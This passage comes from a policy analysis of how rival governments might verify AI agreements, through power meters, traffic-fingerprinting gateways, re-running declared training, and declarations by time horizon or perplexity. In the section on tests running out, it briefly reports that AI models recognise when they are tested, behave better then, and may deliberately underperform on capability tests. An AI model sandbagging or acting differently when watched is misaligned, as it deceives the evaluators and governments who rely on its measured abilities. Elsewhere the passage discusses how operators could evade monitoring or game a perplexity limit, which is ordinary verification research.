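A power meter needs much less access than an inspector. The objection has been that other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, also draws a lot of power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found in April that power readings alone could not distinguish AI training from this other computing, and that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training this way. Two studies from later in the year give some figures.

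*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how to detect training with a power meter for a whole facility. In large training runs, chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts as hardware heats up or slows down, and the researchers track it with a method borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter only has to take two readings a second.

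They also tried eight ways of disguising a run. The best hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At 1,000 sites, that would mean about one false alarm a day, which inspectors could follow up. In small-scale tests, the disguise also raised the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%. If the same held for the 29-day run, it would take 56 to 106 days, giving inspectors more time to notice it.

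However, all the power readings came from a model of a data centre, and a real facility may be noisier or smooth out the signal. The method also relies on detecting a regular rhythm, which some other computing tasks produce too.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used real hardware, but only one chip. He clamped a sensor to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a small model. Two earlier studies had taught programs to recognise training from examples. The programs detected most disguised training, but for some disguises that were not among their examples, the detection rate fell to 43% in one study and 48–88% in the other. Kimpson instead taught his program what permitted work looked like and had it flag everything else. That description of permitted work is a baseline, much like a first declaration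 under New START, except that it describes an activity.

On the test day, the program detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, while the chip was idle. At that rate, 100,000 chips with one sensor each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. However, a large training run would set off thousands of sensors at once, so it would stand out from scattered false alarms.

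The method depends on an accurate baseline. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the program raises alarms almost constantly whenever the chip does that work, so they soon notice the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the baseline, the program can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it, with nothing to alert the inspectors. Inspectors can test for this by running some training themselves, but the test doesn't catch every case.

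### Records that operators cannot rewrite

Chips could also record their own work. Some already have security features that block unapproved software and sign a statement of what the chip did. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University website, Dong favours tamper-evident records of this kind and notes that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

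The mathematics may be sound, but the chips are much less secure. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Many hardware flaws can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing just 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A rival government would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chips.

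Re-running a sample of the declared work avoids relying on the operator's chips:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings it used. It gives inspectors a hash of each record, so it cannot change the record later without their noticing.
2. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the run at random.
3. A data centre that both sides trust starts from one saved copy, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next copy.
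4. It tells the inspectors only whether the two match.

A developer might be able to invent convincing records of training it never did, so the data centre would need further tests to detect them. The two sides would also have to build the data centre so that neither could use it to steal the other's models, which may be harder than the re-running.

Random sampling can be very effective for monitoring training runs because computers can check thousands of records, whereas inspectors under New START checked ten missiles a year. If 0.1% of an operator's records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

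### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

Re-running a computation checks only the records that the operator hands over. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes making a fixed record of all data entering and leaving a data centre as it passes. The operator could not leave anything out afterwards, and the other side would not see the data.

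All the traffic would have to go through a gateway between the AI chips and the outside world. The gateway would handle it as follows:

1. Every packet of data has a header with technical details such as port numbers, and an operator could hide messages in them. The gateway overwrites these details with random values. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a message.
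2. The gateway calculates a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
3. The operator keeps the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
4. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks that it produces the same hash.

If this happens often enough and the results match, inspectors can conclude that declared work took up nearly all of the chips' time. The gateway would therefore supply much of the evidence for compute accounting.

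The inspected side might fear that the gateway is leaking secrets, and the inspectors might fear that the operator has tampered with it. Cankaya and colleagues address both worries with a design in which the two sides never have to trust the same processor. Each side supplies some of the parts and checks the other's through optical splitters, simple pieces of glass fibre that copy a light signal. The operator gets a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors and can confirm that it contains only hashes. Both sides also contribute to every random value, so neither can choose one that encodes a message.

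Short texts are easy to guess from their hashes, a weakness Reinhold and colleagues also found in their prototype for comparing exploits. A chatbot can send its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and there are only about 200,000 possible tokens. An inspector could hash all of them in advance and read the answers by matching the hashes. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues recommend hashing at least ten tokens, or a hundred packets, at a time.

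One estimate of the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 chips is based on the worst case, in which every token travels in its own packet and gets its own hash.

| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output of the data centre | 200 million tokens a second |
| Hashes for the inspectors to store, per year | 200 petabytes |
| Original data for the operator to store, per year | 1,260 petabytes |
| Hard drives for the operator's data | About €22.5 million |

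This is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Grouping packets or compressing data could cut the storage needed by several orders of magnitude. A small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration gateway.

These costs are estimates, because nobody has built the gateway. A software simulation of it handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly one eight-thousandth of the worst-case traffic. Commercial equipment already does some of the gateway's individual tasks at 100 gigabits a second or more, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

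The more serious gaps are in what the gateway could prove:

- It makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, but does not directly stop the work. An operator could still train a prohibited model and keep it inside.
- It must be the only way in or out. Inspectors would have to watch the whole building for hidden cables, radio signals and other connections.
- Repeated AI calculations can give slightly different results, and an operator could hide information in the differences. In the worst case, for 200,000 chips working at full capacity, this could carry 40 megabits a second, enough to take out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that gives exactly the same result every time would close most of this gap, and some developers have started to use it.

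The design also focuses on data centres used to answer customers' questions. A data centre busy with declared training sends out far less data, so inspectors would learn more there by re-running parts of the training or tapping the connections between chips. Cankaya and colleagues mention such taps as a second line of defence, but Baker and colleagues warn that the most thorough kind would require companies to redesign hardware close to the chips.

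### How soon the methods could be ready

Three major reports have assessed how much development these methods still need. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart estimated a separate time for each method in November 2024. Baker and colleagues gave no dates but compared how much work remained on each method.

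| Method | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Comparatively quick, but too unreliable to depend on alone | Likely to be effective | Closest to ready, reliability unclear |
| Power sensors and other devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months | Under 2 years to compare power use with a baseline | Could be added to existing chips, after more research |
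| Re-running declared work | Needs a neutral data centre | 1–5 years | Needs trusted computers and tests for fake records |
| New security features in the chips | Several years | 2–5 years, including devices beside the chips | Severe security problems |

The reports disagree most about devices outside the chips. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort could design, build and deploy them in several months. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around such devices until research is much further along. They also think precise accounts might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

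Developments since then support the more cautious view. Two years after Scher and Thiergart's estimate, Kimpson could find no earlier experiment that compared a chip's power use with a baseline in this way, and tested the idea on a single chip. But the estimates were of how quickly a determined programme might move with serious political support. There has been little such support, so the slow progress does not show that the estimates were wrong.

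Larger trials have begun. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that re-runs work on a rack of H200s with network taps. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it and will publish its results, including failures. These tests should show whether methods that work on one chip also work on a rack, though a rack is still far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

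### Should continuous monitoring come first?

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, examines how 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 combined monitoring and inspection, covering 99 compliance mechanisms. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organisation 47% of the time. Such organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

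They conclude that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate and rely mainly on continuous monitoring. A global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. Inspectors would visit when something looked unusual or a member asked, and would visit the largest sites on a routine schedule. Some unusual readings would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to accuse another openly. Governments have generally been unwilling to do that when the suspect has a powerful ally.

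The figures show what negotiators chose but not how well it worked. International organisations may use cameras and seals more often because many of them inspect civilian plants, where secrecy is less of a problem than at a missile base. The network would also rely on fairly crude information, since power-grid data can show that a site is busy but not what it is doing. And the first AI agreement might well be between the United States and China alone, in which case past two-party treaties suggest that the two countries would inspect each other.

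Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge other differences from past treaties. Chemical weapons have changed so little that inspection rules from 1997 still largely apply, while AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, but the engineers best able to inspect an AI laboratory may earn $500,000 to $3 million in industry.

Daley objects that better monitoring can also make spying easier, and can make an agreement harder to reach. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, so the other side is less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement on the other side use this doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. AI speeds up this cycle because it can draw more conclusions from the same data. A government also has to worry about what a rival's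 future AI systems might find in old records.

A sensor like Kimpson's, which detects training within three seconds, could also record when every permitted run started, stopped or crashed. From a few months of these records, a rival could learn how often a laboratory trained new models and how reliable its equipment was.

Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. A monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it could reveal, and let the inspected side check what the system has collected, kept and passed on. Experts would test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other sources. The fingerprinting gateway partly meets this standard because the operator sees everything the inspectors receive, but even the number of hashes might show how busy the data centre was. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable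 and that nobody knows whether filterability would work against a hostile state.

He also wants an expert panel to test possible ways of cheating under conditions agreed in advance, so that opponents can't block an agreement by raising untested fears. The panel would publish its conclusions and the remaining uncertainty but keep the methods secret. He suggests that countries test monitoring equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, although AI would need much shorter rounds.

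Daley has identified a real danger, but continuous monitoring need not reveal more than occasional inspection. The amount of information that leaves the site probably matters more than how often someone looks. For example, a sealed device that outputs only "match" or "no match" all year might reveal less than a team of engineers who spend one afternoon in the building.

There are signs of interest in joint work. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They want the two countries to find ways to do verification research that both can trust, and they say that practical arrangements will need more testing and talks with governments and companies. They do not speak for either government, but agreement among researchers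 on what to test would be a start.

### When the threshold goes out of date

Even perfect monitoring of a 10^26 FLOP limit would verify only the amount of computation. The limit is useful if larger training runs produce more dangerous models, but that relationship keeps changing as developers find ways to get the same result with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 4 × 10^25 in six months.

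The table shows what this would mean for inspectors, assuming that efficiency improves steadily and H100s run at 40% of capacity.

| Time since the limit was set | Computation for the same result | H100s needed to finish in half a year | Share of half a year's work at a site with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 | 16% |
| 6 months | 4 × 10^25 | 6,500 | 6% |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2,600 | 3% |
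| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 440 | 0.4% |

After six months, a cluster too small for satellites to detect reliably (fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents) could train the model in half a year. After two years, a secret run at a large declared site would take so little time that errors in the accounts could easily hide it.

Developers are already making advanced models below the limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only above 10^26 FLOP would not have covered them. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computation behind the models had usually been too high, so a government relying on outside estimates might have wrongly accused the company of exceeding the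 limit.

Kaplan considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though he credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. A large training run is also one of the few steps in AI development that inspectors could notice before the model is finished. Daley therefore defends a limit on training computation as a warning sign for the near future, but not as a permanent measure. Models can also gain abilities without a new training run, for example by spending longer on each problem, and the limit would not cover that.

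The parties could lower the limit as efficiency improved. To keep it within 10% of its original effect, they would have to revise it about every three weeks, or agree in advance on a formula for lowering it. A formula would avoid constant negotiations but might soon be wrong, since nobody knows how fast efficiency will improve. Each reduction would also bring smaller data centres and more ordinary commercial work under inspection.

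Governments could also try to slow the improvements themselves. Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. Baker and colleagues mention limits on chip production and on expensive experiments with new algorithms, but consider them a costly way to gain time. They doubt that any fixed limit on computation can keep a capability out of reach indefinitely, and think verification should give governments early knowledge of the newest models so that they can prepare defences before others can build the same thing.

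## Declaring what AI models can do

Because the same amount of computation can produce a more capable model every few months, governments might prefer to limit capability rather than computation. Each side would then declare what its models can do, much as New START's parties declared how many warheads their missiles carried. But capability has no natural unit, so a declaration would have to report test results, which soon go out of date.

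### A test score with a date on it

A useful entry would name a model, a date, a test and a score. It would also state which tools the model could use, how much computation it had and how many attempts it got. For example, a laboratory might declare that on 1 March its Model A completed half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, calls this length of task the model's time horizon. Its testers time skilled people on many tasks, have the model try the same ones, and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the best public models had reached about 27 hours, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.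 If that pace continues,

current horizon = declared horizon × 2^(age in months / 3.6)

| Age of the declaration | Declared horizon | Horizon of the newest models | Declared figure too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 27 hours | 33 hours | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 27 hours | 48 hours | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 27 hours | 86 hours | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 27 hours | 272 hours | 10 |

The entry for Model A would still be true after a year, but the laboratory would have better models by then. To keep the declared figure within 10% of the current one, the parties would need a new declaration about every 15 days. In practice, capability jumps when a new model is ready and then stays level for a while, so a notification for each new model would work better than a fixed timetable.

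The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model's declared horizon were 27 hours, the true figure might be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Under a treaty that capped the horizon at 40 hours, nobody could be sure whether that model complied, although a series of scores from the same test would still show how fast a laboratory was improving.

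A horizon 3.2 times as long also does not make a model 3.2 times as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Other skills that matter to armed forces may have improved at different rates.

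Success on tests may not carry over to real work either. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Two governments could therefore report very different horizons for equally good models just by choosing different tasks.

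Tests also become too easy as models improve. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said early in the year that models had nearly exhausted a set of tasks METR had just expanded. Once a model passes almost every task, its score shows only the minimum it can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million, and the best public models are already close to completing half of all tasks that long. METR adds that AI systems typically recognise when they are being tested and behave better because of it. It also warns that capable models may deliberately underperform on tests of ability, which would make a declaration understate their abilities even if the laboratory was honest.

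### Changes that need no new model

A laboratory's best model may be one it has not released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes three unreleased models shown in charts that Anthropic published in December. The models date from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. A declaration that covered only released models would have omitted all three, and a defence ministry might never release its models.

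The abilities of a declared model can also change while its weights stay the same. If a user connects it to a web browser, lets it run its own code and has several copies share the work, it may complete tasks that it failed when it was tested.

Spending more on computation when the model is in use can have a similar effect. Suppose a model writes a working exploit for a certain program in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

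1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

A declared success rate of 5% would be accurate even if anyone who paid for 50 attempts would usually get a working exploit. The user would need to recognise which attempt succeeded, but this is easy because an exploit either gets into the test computer or does not. A declaration would be more informative if it showed how the success rate rises with spending, but somebody would have to pay for the extra tests.

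### OpenAI's case for perplexity

On 30 November 2026, two leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart AI can get. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that laboratories would need safeguards in place before each step up. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying the limits could rise as safety measures earn more confidence and people's own abilities grow.

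The suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A week earlier, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued for comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. A language model reads one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose a test text has four tokens, and the model gave the ones that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4:

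1. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1/256.
2. The fourth root of 1/256 is 1/4, which is the typical probability per token.
3. Turning that upside down gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

If a better model had given every token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would be 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm, which for a text of n tokens is

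log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on. The two models in the example would score 1.39 and 0.69. Researchers also call this figure pretraining loss, because pretraining, the first stage of training, consists of reducing it.

OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code that was not in their training data. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the results and the abilities Pachocki associates with them.

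| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | More major abilities, which Pachocki cannot predict |

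Pachocki's best argument is that perplexity has stayed useful while other tests have not. The measure has stayed the same for years, and lower values have reliably come before new abilities. When OpenAI switched to the model with a perplexity of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single office chat thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027 and that safety researchers would struggle to keep up. Developers would therefore agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, and then set the next limit.

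A perplexity limit, unlike a limit on training computation, would account for more efficient training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who prefers perplexity to computation for this reason.

METR's analysis of these figures also shows how quickly a perplexity declaration would go out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, it would fall by 0.078 in six months, nearly the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. The recent trend may not be exact, because OpenAI's test sample was small and, as Mowshowitz notes, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is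 partly a measurement artefact.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw serious problems in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. A cap on perplexity would encourage laboratories to put more effort into that stage, which has its own safety problems. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game.

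Good evidence supports the first objection. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If the laboratories had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but hardly affected the rest of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

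In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how fast capability rises when perplexity stays the same, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap on perplexity might therefore slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading private models, especially if a cap drove all their developers' effort into later training. Those models might then improve at more than 52% of their uncapped rate.

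Unusually, a laboratory gaming a perplexity limit would want a worse score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. A less obvious trick could also work. In the four-token example, if the better model gave one token a probability of one in a million instead of 1/2, its perplexity would rise from 2 to 53, though it would predict the other three just as well.

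Larsen and colleagues think outside auditors would catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data. The auditors could also train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. Cases would be harder if a company changed its training method for a legitimate reason and raised the model's perplexity as a side effect.

Scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable either, since models split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose Model A splits a text into 1,200 tokens with a perplexity of 4, and Model B splits it into 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 5. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by comparing totals:

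- Model A: 1,200 × ln 4 = 1,664
- Model B: 1,000 × ln 5 = 1,609

Model B predicted the text slightly better even though its perplexity was higher. A shared test text would also be necessary, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make one fairly easily. Even then, the ranking would not always match real ability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate, because perplexity also depends on the model's confidence.

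A limit would not stop laboratories from finding better training methods and saving them for later. Kaplan raises this problem, and Larsen and colleagues see it as a major weakness. A company that left the agreement could apply all its saved methods at once and quickly make up most of the lost time. Russia and America could similarly have loaded their stored warheads onto missiles they already had. Stolen or leaked methods could also speed up other countries' progress.

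Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. That seems right for companies that mostly want to slow down together and could improve the rules as they went. For rival governments, gaming is a much more serious problem, because each would expect the other to look for loopholes.

### Taking readings during training

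Perplexity may be more useful as a warning than as a limit, because developers can measure it before a model is finished. They already measure loss during pretraining, and testing a half-trained model on a short text takes very little computation and needs no human comparison group. Kaplan notes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Two governments could add such a test to the re-running of declared training. Each side would write part of a secret test text, so that neither could train its models on all of it. After confirming that a saved copy of the model was genuine, the trusted data centre would test the copy on this text and report only whether the model had reached the limit.

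Readings like these would resemble those from the enrichment monitor on the pipes at Natanz, which measured the uranium while the plant was still processing it. Loss often drops further near the end of pretraining, when developers make smaller adjustments to the model, so the limit for a half-trained model would need a safety margin. The readings would stop being informative once reinforcement learning began. They also could not reveal a training run at an undeclared site, so inspectors would still have to find the chips.

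The results would be sensitive. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's perplexity gives competitors a clearer picture of its position. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave outside evaluators unusually deep access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. A rival government would be much harder to trust with such access than an outside evaluator.

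More access would not settle every dispute. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is the likely cause. In November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on METR's public report, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR said that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. If people can disagree this much about a company that let evaluators in, two governments are likely to disagree even more about a limit that one accuses the other of breaking.

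### Who has to report what

The main reporting rules apply to companies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models that it presumes to pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a detailed way to follow the Act. The deadlines below for all three come from the texts as adopted.

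| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Release of a new model above the threshold | At or before release | Event notification |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Event notification |
| SB 53 | Assessment of catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use of its models | Normally every three months | Snapshot |
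| EU AI Act | A model reaches the threshold, or the company learns that it will | Two weeks | Event notification |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Event notification |
| EU code | Release of a model with systemic risk | Normally before release | Event notification |
| EU code | Time since the last report on one of a company's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions | Snapshot |
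| EU code | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Event notification |
| US–China channel | AI incident, not yet defined | No public deadline | Event notification |

None of these amounts to continuous monitoring. The EU code's six-monthly update is the closest to New START's half-yearly exchange, but companies can skip it if, for example, the model's capabilities have not changed. A release or an accident triggers most of the other duties. SB 53's internal-use reports and the EU's two-week notice are more useful for early warning because they can cover models that nobody outside the company has used.

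SB 53 and the EU Act both rely on the amount of training computation. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that such laws assume capability comes from ever larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. The Claude models that Kaplan put below 10^26 FLOP support this warning, because SB 53 would not have required a report on their release unless further training took them over the threshold. The EU's lower threshold would probably have covered more of them.

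The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that the companies agreed to establish standards and best practices for making their systems safer, and that discussing perplexity could help. Agreeing to set standards does not itself require the companies to report anything, so what outsiders learn will depend on what the standards require.

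Of the arrangements in the table, only the channel between Washington and Beijing would have governments report to each other. It resulted from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting planned for November. The channel is a political commitment, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. How the two countries would take the dialogue and the channel forward was still under discussion at a Brookings event on 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

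These measures leave out most of what an arms control agreement would need to cover. The EU Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 regulates developers rather than foreign governments. From a call about an accident, Beijing or Washington would learn that something had gone wrong, but not what the other side's best model could do. New START's notifications also passed between permanent government offices, so a working channel could one day carry notices of new models or large training runs. That looks unlikely soon. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said that talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance".
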